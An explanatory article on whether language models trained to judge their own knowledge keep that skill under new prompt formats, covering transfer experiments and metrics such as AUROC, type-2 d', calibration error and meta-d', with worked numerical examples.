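# Whether language models' self-knowledge transfers across changes in prompt format

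## What a test of self-knowledge across prompt formats is

A test of self-knowledge across prompt formats trains a language model to judge itself under one kind of prompt, then scores it under a kind that was absent from the training. The model may judge itself by saying whether it knows something, attaching a confidence to an answer, or declining to answer. Researchers train models to do this because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers have little basis for deciding which to trust. The training usually relies on one way of asking, but people who later use the model will ask in other ways, and the skill may not transfer.

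One trivia question shows what can change. In which English county was Henry I born? (Yorkshire.) An experimenter can put this to a model in at least five ways:

1. Ask for the answer.
2. In a fresh conversation, ask whether the model knows the answer, yes or no.
3. Ask for the answer together with a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. Ask for the answer, but allow "I don't know" as a reply.
5. Show the question next to another one and ask which of the two the model is more likely to get right.

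The question comes from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with short answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) compares the confidence score with the choice between two questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses the yes-or-no question and the "I don't know" option.

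Asking for Henry's county is a direct question, while asking whether the model knows the county is a meta question about the model itself. Park and colleagues put the two in separate conversations so that the model cannot stand by an answer it has just written. If the model answers "Yorkshire" every time, it should say yes to the meta question, give a high number for its confidence, answer when it could have declined, and choose the question about Henry over one where it would be guessing. If it would wrongly have answered "Kent", all four judgements should be the opposite.

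Self-knowledge is whatever a model can correctly report or use about itself. In the example, it is whether the model knows one particular fact. Definitions vary between papers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to a model's grasp of the limits of its knowledge, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also includes accurate predictions about its own behaviour and reasoning. Metacognition, the psychologists' word for monitoring and steering one's own thinking, is a looser term still, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of it for language models. Most of the experiments measure something narrower called metacognitive skill, which is how well a model's confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.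 A model that is good at trivia and always says yes when asked whether it knows an answer will usually be correct about itself, but it has a response bias rather than metacognitive skill, and a useful score has to distinguish the two.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, so that it gets better at one job. To teach the confidence score, Steyvers and colleagues paired each question with a reply that states an answer and a number, as in "Yorkshire, 0.62". For trivia they used 800 such pairs. The prompt format is the form in which an experimenter asks for the judgement: the wording, the scale for the reply, and whether the model has to report, choose, refuse or pass the question on. Zero-shot format transfer is an improvement in a format of which the training held no examples. (Many papers also use "zero-shot" for any prompt without worked examples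 in it, a looser sense.)

### The transfer design

Call the confidence score format A and the choice between two questions format B. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Score the untrained model in A and in B, on questions that the training will not use.
2. Fine-tune the model in A only.
3. Score it again in A and in B.
4. Compare the gain in B with the gain in A.

The test needs a baseline in B from before training, because models start from very different places. Before any training, Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for confidence scores and computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. The model scored 0.53 on grade-school maths problems and 0.75 on trivia. After training, it scored 0.76 on maths. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether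 the model had learned a great deal or almost nothing, since 0.76 on trivia would have been an improvement of only 0.01.

The baseline in A shows whether the training worked. If the score in A did not rise, there is no improvement to transfer. Accuracy also has to stay the same, because a model that learns more trivia during training gets a different set of questions wrong afterwards, and that alone can change its score. Steyvers and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training on the model's own most frequent answer, right or wrong, and accuracy changed by 0.01.

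A second copy of the model, trained in format B (choosing) and tested in format A (rating), shows how much training can raise the score in B at all. If practice in choosing barely improves the model's choosing, it is unsurprising that practice in rating didn't improve it either. The second copy also shows whether transfer works better in one direction than the other. A model that can rate every question accurately has all it needs to rank any two of them, but practice in ranking provides an order without a scale. A failure to transfer from choosing to rating could therefore be due to the missing scale, which wouldn't explain a failure to transfer from rating to choosing. An experimenter who tested only one direction would not know which kind of failure had occurred.

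### How far apart two formats are

The smallest change is to reword the question. For example, "Do you know the answer?" becomes "Could you answer this correctly?", and the model still replies yes or no.

A new answer scale changes what the model has to write, such as a decimal, a percentage or one of five words. Models can learn quite arbitrary scales. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to express five levels of confidence with labels running from "lowest" to "highest". They also tried the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom, which worked very slightly better. It would be unreasonable to expect a model trained to use these names to be equally good with percentages immediately, even if it can tell its correct arithmetic answers from its incorrect ones.

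The largest change is a new task, and each task requires something different of the model. Reporting confidence requires placing it on a scale, while comparing two questions only requires ranking them. To refuse well, a model needs a cut-off for how unsure is too unsure. To delegate well, which means handing the question to a person or a stronger model when appropriate, it also needs to estimate how well the other party would do.

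This ordering is rough, and a change that looks trivial can substantially hurt performance. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Before the change, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave its answers matched how often they were right. With the new option, both accuracy and calibration dropped. The model avoided "none of the above" even after five worked examples, and twenty did not help. No one had trained it on either version, so the format alone caused the drop.

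A change of subject matter differs from a change of format. If a model is trained to state its confidence on trivia and then asked for its confidence on contract law, the format stays the same and only the subject changes. Papers tend to call both kinds of transfer generalization, and sometimes report them as a single number. In their tests across tasks, Steyvers and colleagues trained models on general knowledge, maths and trivia and tested them on medicine, law and popular misconceptions, so the task and the subject changed together. They also scored the trained models on the new subjects in the training format, which lets a reader estimate how much of any loss is due to the subject. Park and colleagues tested a new prompt, new datasets and new languages separately.

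The question that the model rates its confidence on also has a format, such as multiple choice with four options or fill-in-the-blank. An experimenter can switch between the two while asking for the confidence in exactly the same way. This is also called format generalization, although the model doesn't have to judge itself in a new way.

### One signal or many routines

Practice in one format might help in another because the model may have a single internal signal of how likely it is to be right, which it uses in every format. Steyvers and colleagues describe how this could work for their two tasks. When comparing two questions, the model computes a hidden confidence for each and ranks them, and when asked for a number, it expresses the same hidden confidence in digits. If so, training that improves the signal should raise scores in both formats, whichever one the training used. The model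 should also be unsure about the same questions in every format.

The rival hypothesis is that the model learns a separate routine for each format. It learns what a good confidence score looks like for a given kind of question, but this is unconnected to what it does when it has to choose. Training in one format would then not improve performance in the other, and a model trained in both at once would do only about as well in each as a model trained in that format alone.

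The two hypotheses are not strict opposites, because two formats can share a signal without sharing the way the model reads it out. If fine-tuning leaves the signal unchanged and only teaches the model to turn it into decimals, the training would not carry over to the choice format, even though both formats use the same signal. A failed transfer is therefore evidence against a shared signal but does not rule it out. A mixture of shared and format-specific signals is also plausible. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that finds both general and task-specific confidence signals in the human brain. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question whether the skill is general or task-specific in language models.

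How informative a success is depends on how much the test format differs from the training format. If a model was trained on "Do you know the answer?" and tested on "Could you answer this correctly?", a narrow routine would be enough to succeed, since the two prompts look alike and call for the same one-word reply. Both hypotheses therefore predict success. Success becomes informative when the old routine can't be applied to the new format. For this reason, Park and colleagues used an "I don't know" test, which drops the meta question and measures only whether the model declines to answer.

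A failed test is harder to interpret, because a model can know something about itself and still be unable to put it in the required form. Lin and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuned GPT-3 would write a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had occurred in its training. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the confidence targets in the training data took only a few distinct values, the trained model used just 12 different numbers on the trivia test. When they added a little random noise to the targets, it used 81, and its judgement was no better or worse. If output habits can change this easily without affecting judgement, a poor score on an unfamiliar scale may reflect those habits rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

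One remedy is to test whether a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and to ignore how high the numbers are. As Steyvers and colleagues note, a model trained only on a choice task has never had to produce a confidence number, so we shouldn't expect its numbers to be well calibrated. Testing the order is fairer because the order can be right even when the scale is badly chosen. Another remedy is to skip the written reply and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Adding a few worked examples to the prompt would also help, but the test would no longer be zero-shot.

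### The first experiments, 2022 to 2024

Generalization was a major concern in early work on trained self-knowledge, but researchers mostly varied the questions and kept the prompt format the same.

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each came with GPT-3's own answer, right or wrong, and a confidence equal to GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. The questions with many right answers were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21% in training, so the model had to be more confident on them than it had been trained to be.

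The model's calibration partly carried over to the new questions. On questions with many answers, the squared gap between confidence and outcome averaged 22.0 (lower is better), against 34.1 for a baseline that always gave the same confidence, though the model was still underconfident. On multiplication and division it did no better than the baseline (15.5 against 15.3), but difficulty had changed little there and a fixed confidence was hard to beat. The prompt format stayed the same throughout. Lin and colleagues also trained one version of the model to express confidence in words and another to mark its answers true or false, but they tested each only in the format it was trained on. They wrote that the content and format of the questions had not shifted much, and left tests on chat, long answers and forecasting to others.

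Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a wider range of subjects. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded how often it was right. Then they added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict that share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". When trained only on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on grade-school maths problems and 0.61 on completing story passages. Adding the arithmetic, Python and story questions to the training raised the AUROC to 0.85 on stories and 0.88 on Python, so much of the skill had not transferred from trivia alone. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On the story passages, the model trained only on trivia gave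 low probabilities to nearly everything.

P(IK) responded sensibly to relevant source material in the prompt, even though its training included none. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the figure rose to 78%. This generalization is striking, but the method of eliciting confidence again stayed the same, since every prediction came from the same attached output. Kadavath and colleagues also considered having the model state its confidence in words as a percentage, but early trials showed no major gains, and they continued with only the attached output.

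In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to a new question format separately from transfer to new subjects and to questions with no known answer. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on roughly 20,000 graded answers, so that a model shown a question and a proposed answer would estimate the probability that the answer was correct. For the format test, they trained on open-ended questions and tested on multiple choice, and also the reverse. Both directions worked nearly as well as training in the matching format, though going from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder. In that direction, fine-tuning the model itself worked, but training a small classifier on top of a frozen model did not.

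This is a good two-way transfer test, but it varied only the format of the question being judged. The request for a judgement was the same in both formats: is this answer correct, no or yes? What transferred also may not have been self-knowledge. Mistral 7B, trained in this way, was better at spotting the errors of a different model, LLaMA-2 7B, than LLaMA-2 was at spotting its own. Kadavath and colleagues had also worried that a model might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing about itself. When they compared two of their own models, each gave a P(IK) around 6 percentage points higher to the questions that it alone could answer. That is weak evidence of self-knowledge, and the Mistral result, from Kapoor and colleagues, points against it.

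## How metacognitive skill is measured

Every measure of metacognitive skill compares what the model claimed about each question with whether it knew the answer. The claim is easy to record, but whether the model knew is harder to establish because researchers must first decide what counts as knowing.

### What counts as knowing

Suppose a model answers the question about Henry I ten times, writing "Yorkshire" six times and "Kent" four times. Does it know the county?

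The simplest rule, which Park and colleagues use, is to mark a single answer. Under this rule, this model knows the county on the runs where it answers correctly and doesn't know it on the others. This limits how well any model can score when judging its own knowledge. If this model correctly judges that it is more likely to be right than wrong, it will say yes, but that yes will be marked wrong four times in ten.

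Another rule measures how well the model knows something by the probability it gives to the right answer. In multiple choice, an experimenter can read this probability off the options. For open questions, the experimenter can estimate it by sampling many answers and taking the share that are right. This rule treats knowledge as a matter of degree, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 gets a score of 0.6.

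Another method measures how much the samples agree with one another, which requires no answer key. In this example, agreement also happens to be 0.6. But if the model had given the wrong answer "Kent" nine times out of ten, agreement would be 0.9 and the share of right answers at most 0.1. A model trained to predict agreement learns how consistent its answers would be, which is useful only to the extent that its consistent answers are correct.

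Errors in marking answers can be large enough to reverse a finding. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia and search-engine questions. A program marked the answers by matching them against lists of accepted ones. When people checked 1,200 of them, they found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly where the right name was inside a longer sentence. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. With better marking, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. The same problem affects tests across formats, because a prompt that invites longer answers will lead to more correct answers being marked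 wrong than one that invites a single word.

The timing of the question also matters. Park and colleagues ask the meta question in a separate conversation, so the model has to predict. Other experiments ask for confidence with the answer or after it, when the model can also judge what it has written, and this extra information may improve its score. If one format asks before the answer and the other asks after it, timing alone could explain a difference between the two scores.

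### Raw alignment

The most obvious score is the share of questions on which the model's claim matches the outcome, meaning it said yes and was right or said no and was wrong. Park and colleagues call this raw alignment. It is easy to understand, but response bias can inflate it. For example, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly scores 90% by always saying yes.

A model can score equally well by saying no when the questions are hard. Park and colleagues gave Korean questions to an untrained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba. It answered fewer than 2% correctly, but its raw alignment was 95%.

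Raw alignment can also fall while a model's self-judgement improves. After training, the same model's raw alignment on a set of search-engine questions dropped from 83% to 62% because the model no longer said no to nearly every question. Yet its yes and no answers had become a better guide to which questions it could answer.

### Type-2 d′

The remedy comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well an observer tells a signal from noise. They call answering a question the type-1 task and judging one's own answer the type-2 task. For the type-2 task, two rates matter:

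- The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model said "yes, I know".
- The false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions on which it said the same.

A model that says yes to everything has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1. What we want to know is how far apart the two rates are, and type-2 d′ expresses the gap in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

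Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means performance is at chance. Park and colleagues treat a d′ of 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't isolate metacognitive skill, because the result also depends on how willing the model is to say yes. In a simple illustration, the model has an internal confidence in each answer, and these confidences form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, with centres one standard deviation apart. The model says yes whenever its confidence passes a cut-off. With the cut-off halfway between the centres, it says yes to 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong. If it becomes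 more willing to say yes, the rates might rise to 93% and 69%. The simple difference shrinks from 38 points to 24, although the model can tell right from wrong as well as before. The difference between the z-scores of the two rates is 1 in both cases.

Park and colleagues do not print hit and false-alarm rates, but they can be worked out from accuracy, the share of yes replies, and the share of those yes replies that came with a wrong answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the figures are 92.68%, 96.34% and 6.72%. Out of 10,000 questions:

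1. Gemini answers 9,268 correctly and 732 wrongly.
2. It says yes to 9,634.
3. Of those, 6.72%, or 647, went with a wrong answer, which leaves 8,987 that went with a right one.
4. The hit rate is 8,987 / 9,268 = 0.970.
5. The false-alarm rate is 647 / 732 = 0.884.
6. d′ is z(0.970) − z(0.884), or 1.876 − 1.197 = 0.68.

The same steps apply to Qwen2.5 3B after Park and colleagues trained it to match its yes and no replies to its answers. Its accuracy is 51.20%, it replies yes to 51.41% of questions, and 29.78% of those yes replies accompany a wrong answer.

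| Per 10,000 questions | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen2.5 3B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right, said yes | 8,987 | 3,610 |
| Right, said no | 281 | 1,510 |
| Wrong, said yes | 647 | 1,531 |
| Wrong, said no | 85 | 3,349 |
| Hit rate | 0.970 | 0.705 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.884 | 0.314 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.876 | 0.539 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | 1.197 | −0.485 |
| Type-2 d′ | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Raw alignment | 90.71% | 69.59% |

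Gemini scores 21 points higher than Qwen on raw alignment but lower on d′. The reason is in the "wrong, said no" row, where Gemini said no to 85 of the 732 questions it got wrong. Saying yes to every question would have raised Gemini's raw alignment slightly, to 92.68%, but lowered Qwen's to 51.20%, so Qwen's replies do carry information about which questions it can answer.

Gemini's false-alarm rate is also based on few questions. In a test of 1,000, it would depend on 73 wrong answers, and d′ would change noticeably if Gemini's yes-or-no responses to a handful of them were different. If a model always answers yes, both z values are infinite and d′ is undefined.

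### AUROC

A numerical confidence rating shows how sure the model was, which a yes or no does not. The experimenter can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible confidence cut-off and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The AUROC can be computed by hand for a few questions. Suppose a model gave confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three right answers, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two wrong ones. That makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same if every confidence is divided by ten or replaced with words that keep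 the same order.

Models that reply only yes or no can still have graded confidence. Park and colleagues calculate it as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), using the probabilities the model gives to the words "Yes" and "No". For the trained Qwen2.5 3B, this gives an AUROC of 0.755. If we use only its yes and no replies, every pair with the same reply is a tie, and the AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2, or about 0.70. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the drop of nearly 0.06 comes from the coarser answers.

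The two measures can also differ on how much a model has learned. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, had a d′ of only 0.20 but an AUROC of 0.67, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63 if the bell curves are equal. Training raised its d′ to 0.93 and its AUROC to 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.96. The model therefore improved by 0.73 on its yes and no replies, but by only about 0.33 on the underlying probabilities. Apparently, the probabilities already contained much of the information before training, but the replies did not reflect it. Park and colleagues found that the untrained model's probabilities were bunched in the middle of the scale, where a small fluctuation can turn a yes into a no. The two measures largely agree for the 3B model, so this is not a general objection to the training, but it shows that a gain in d′ can come partly from the model replying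 more decisively.

### Calibration

AUROC ignores calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. The usual measure of that match, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

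where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 99% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.19, since all its answers fall into one bin. Training it to report 80% for every answer lowers its ECE to 0. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is still 0.5 because it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

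Cacioli gives the reverse case. A model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, far worse than that of the model that always says 80%, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. This model is better for choosing which answers to check, but deciding whether an 80% chance is good enough also requires calibration.

Real training falls between these extremes. Park and colleagues applied the calibration training of Kapoor and colleagues to Qwen2.5 3B. ECE fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, while AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 and d′ from 0.29 to 0.41. An engineer can also lower ECE without changing the model, by rescaling its confidences.

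Lin and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, so an improvement in it does not show which of them changed.

### Is type-2 d′ free of bias?

Park and colleagues present d′ as a measure that controls for response bias, and it clearly does so better than raw alignment. But d′ is completely unaffected by a general willingness to say yes only if the two bell curves have the same width.

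In 2001 the psychologists Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler proposed a measure of awareness called a′, which applies the d′ calculation to confidence ratings. They intended it to be free of response bias. In 2007 Evans and Azzopardi, in *Evaluation of a 'bias-free' measure of awareness*, calculated that a′ should change when people change how often they report high confidence. In their first experiment, a′ varied with response bias in every participant. In their second, they raised a′ by manipulating the bias. Park and colleagues cite both papers but do not discuss what the dispute implies for their own measure.

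In the two-choice tasks that psychologists favour, the bell-curve assumption behind d′ cannot hold exactly. A person decides whether a stimulus was A or B by checking which side of a line the evidence falls on, and is more confident the further it falls from the line. The wrong answers therefore come from the tail of a bell curve that lies on the wrong side of the line, and that tail is not itself bell-shaped.

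Trivia questions have no such line, so the shape of the curves has to be measured. Cacioli did this for the four open models, using the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the measure of confidence. This average is high when the model gave the words high probabilities. Bell curves fitted the data well, but the assumption of equal widths did not hold. The ratio of the width for wrong answers to the width for right ones was 0.78 for Mistral 7B, 1.01 for Gemma-2 and 1.18 for the base version of Llama-3, which has no instruction training.

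Cacioli's figures can be used to calculate how each model's d′ would change with the cut-off, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. With a strict cut-off, at which a model accepts 10% of its wrong answers as correct, Mistral would score 1.29 and Llama-3 1.38, which is almost a tie. With a lenient cut-off, at which it accepts 90% of them, Mistral would drop to 0.72 and Llama-3 would rise to 1.84.

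This casts doubt on the comparison between Gemini and Qwen, since their false-alarm rates are far apart (0.884 and 0.314). If Gemini's widths had Mistral's ratio of 0.78, its d′ would be about 1.05 at Qwen's false-alarm rate, and Qwen's lead would disappear. If they had Llama-3's ratio, Gemini's d′ would be about 0.37 and the lead would be larger. We can't determine which ratio is closer to Gemini's from a single pair of rates. We can safely conclude that Gemini's raw alignment is a poor guide to its metacognitive skill, but it is much less certain that Qwen, a 3-billion-parameter model, has overtaken it.

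The gain of Qwen2.5 3B from its own training is better supported. Its d′ rose by 0.73 as its false-alarm rate went from 0.15 to 0.31. Over that range, unequal widths like those Cacioli found would change d′ by only about 0.1.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), the largest test of such measures, examined 17 of them on human data. They depended only weakly on response bias and overall confidence, but many depended strongly on task performance, which suggests that bias may not be the main problem. The weak dependence on bias is reassuring about moderate bias in people, but less so about a language model that says yes 96% of the time. None of the measures discussed so far addresses the dependence on task performance.

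### Meta-d′ and the difficulty of the task

Judging one's own answers is easier when the task is easier. In a two-choice task with strong evidence, the few errors come from cases where the evidence fell close to the decision boundary, which are also the cases where anyone would feel unsure. Under the standard model, an observer who uses the evidence perfectly reaches an AUROC of about 0.66 when the task is hard enough to limit accuracy to 69%, and about 0.80 when accuracy is 84%. This increase does not reflect better metacognitive skill, which is perfect in both cases.

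Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′ to remove this effect, along with that of response bias. It works as follows for a task with two possible stimuli, A and B:

1. Compute the ordinary, type-1 d′ from the answers. It is z(share of B stimuli called B) − z(share of A stimuli called B), and it measures how well the observer tells A from B.
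2. Look at the confidence ratings given to right and wrong answers.
3. Find the type-1 d′ that an ideal observer, one who wastes none of the evidence, would need in order to produce those ratings. This is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by the d′ from step 1. The result is the M-ratio, which measures metacognitive efficiency.

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings contain all the information that went into the answers. At 0.7, the observer rates its answers as if it had seen weaker evidence than it did. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer gains information between answering and rating.

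*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same prompt as the judgment. Each task used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, all below the ideal.

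AUROC closely tracked task difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′ across the nine combinations of model and task. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, while its M-ratio did not. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging sentiment than Mistral had when distinguishing speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. DeepSeek's AUROC was higher because its task was easier. These results are the best evidence in the language-model literature against comparing AUROCs across tasks of different difficulty.

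Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and overall confidence, but they recommend it wherever it can be used.

Researchers disagree about where meta-d′ can be used. Park and colleagues write that it is strictly limited to tasks with two alternatives, so it can't be applied to trivia questions, which have countless possible answers. (The survey by Liu and colleagues lists Park and colleagues among the users of meta-d′, but they report type-2 d′.) Cacioli used the M-ratio on trivia in an earlier version of his paper, then dropped it as undefined for such questions. Servajean and Servajean argue that one can relabel each answer as "correct" or "incorrect" and proceed as before, although some of the assumptions may no longer hold.

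The disagreement is partly about words, since software will produce a number either way, but Cacioli has the better argument that the number no longer measures efficiency. In a two-choice task, d′ comes from the choices between A and B and meta-d′ comes from the confidence ratings, so their ratio is informative. An open question involves no choice between A and B. After the relabelling, both quantities come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model is like. Cacioli found that the remaining variation closely followed the ratio of the bell-curve widths, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

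An experimenter who wants an M-ratio for factual knowledge can change the task instead, for example by showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it is true or false. This restores a real choice between two alternatives, but it also tests recognition instead of recall, and a model may be better at judging its own accuracy on one than on the other.

### Information-based measures

A different approach is to ask how much uncertainty the model's confidence removes. Before seeing the confidence, we are unsure whether a given answer is right. The amount of this uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy H, which is largest when half the answers are right and small when nearly all of them are. The mutual information I is the average amount by which the confidence reduces it. Cacioli divides one by the other:

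meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it always reveals whether the answer is correct. The calculation doesn't require normal distributions or a two-choice task, so it can be applied to trivia questions without modification.

We can apply this measure to the yes and no replies in the table. Gemini's accuracy of 93% leaves 0.38 bits of uncertainty per question, and its reply removes 0.007 of them, or about 2%. Qwen starts from 1.00 bits, and its reply removes 0.114, or about 11%. Qwen therefore leads by a factor of 6 on this measure, compared with 1.5 on d′. The lead is larger here because Gemini rarely replies no, and a reply that hardly varies carries little information, however apt the exceptions are. This sensitivity to response bias is appropriate for describing how useful the replies are to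 a reader, but it is a drawback for describing how well the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Estimates from limited data are also too high, because some association between confidence and correctness will appear by chance. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidences among the questions 2,000 times and subtracting from the estimate the information that remains.

The values for the four models on trivia, with word probabilities as the confidence, ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raises Llama-3's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma-2's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Ranking the four models by how informative their confidence was gives the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained. But two rankings of four models will match by chance one time in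 24, and AUROC also put the models in this order, so these results give little reason yet to prefer the more complex measure.

### Comparing scores across two formats

AUROC is the fairest of these measures for testing transfer between formats if the questions and graded answers are the same in both.

The main reason to use AUROC rather than ECE is that it depends only on the order of the confidences, which a model can get right on a scale it has never practised. ECE penalises a model for choosing the numbers badly, and it cannot be computed in a format without numbers, such as a choice between two questions. AUROC carries over to that format directly. Suppose each pair contains one question the model answers correctly and one it answers wrongly, and the model picks the one it is more confident about. The share of pairs in which it picks the question it answers correctly is then an AUROC.

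AUROC's known dependence on task difficulty is less of a problem here than it was for Servajean and Servajean, who compared different tasks. Two formats can share the same questions and answers, which makes their difficulty equal. This only works if the experimenter marks one set of answers and uses it for both formats. If each format elicits its own answers, accuracy may differ between them, and the AUROCs are no longer comparable. When a format lets the model reply "I don't know", the experimenter has to get the missing answers by asking those questions again without that option.

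A coarser confidence scale can also lower the score. The trained Qwen2.5 3B lost nearly 0.06 in AUROC when its confidence was reduced to yes or no, and a loss of that size could be mistaken for a partial failure to transfer. One solution is to use the word probabilities in both formats. If a model's maker doesn't reveal them, researchers can split the finer scale into yes and no at the point where the model says yes to the same share of its wrong answers as in the coarser format. They can then compare the shares of right answers that get a yes (the hit rates) without assuming that confidence follows bell curves.

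When a paper reports only yes and no replies, type-2 d′ is the best available substitute. It is most trustworthy when the two formats have similar false-alarm rates. A reader can calculate those rates if the paper gives, for each format, the accuracy, the share of yes replies, and the share of yes replies that were wrong.

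## Changing only the wording or the answer scale

A model with no training in self-judgement will still report a confidence when asked, and the confidence it reports depends partly on the wording of the request and the answer scale. Readers need to know how large this variation is before they can judge a claim of transfer. If rewording the prompt shifts an untrained model's AUROC by 0.05, a gain of 0.05 in a new format after training may reflect only the choice of wording.

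### Moving the cut-off or changing the signal

A new prompt can change a score in two ways. It can make the model more or less willing to say yes, which moves the cut-off, or it can change the signal, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the following invented example, a model has answered 500 questions correctly and 500 wrongly, and an experimenter uses three different prompts to ask the model whether it knows the answers.

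| Invented figures | "Do you know the answer?" | "Are you certain you know the answer?" | "Would a teacher say you know the answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, said yes | 420 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 380 of 500 |
| Wrong, said yes | 250 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 290 of 500 |
| Share of yes replies | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Type-2 d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The word "certain" halves the number of yes replies but leaves d′ at 1.0, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fall by the same number of standard deviations. The wording has therefore changed only the cut-off for answering yes. The prompt about the teacher produces exactly as many yes replies as the first prompt, but d′ drops by half. An experimenter with access to graded confidences can undo a shift in the cut-off by choosing a different one, but no choice of cut-off will restore the lost d′.

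Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) estimates the two quantities separately for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, again using the average log-probability of the answer's words as the confidence. One test used system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) that encouraged cautious or liberal answering. In theory, such prompts should move only the cut-off. The cautious prompt moved it by at most 0.11 standard deviations, but it also made the models' confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, lowering a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths by 0.11 to 0.25. The two instruction-trained models also refused 8% and 11% of the questions. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also affected more than the cut-off. Between the lowest and highest settings, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 even though accuracy fell.

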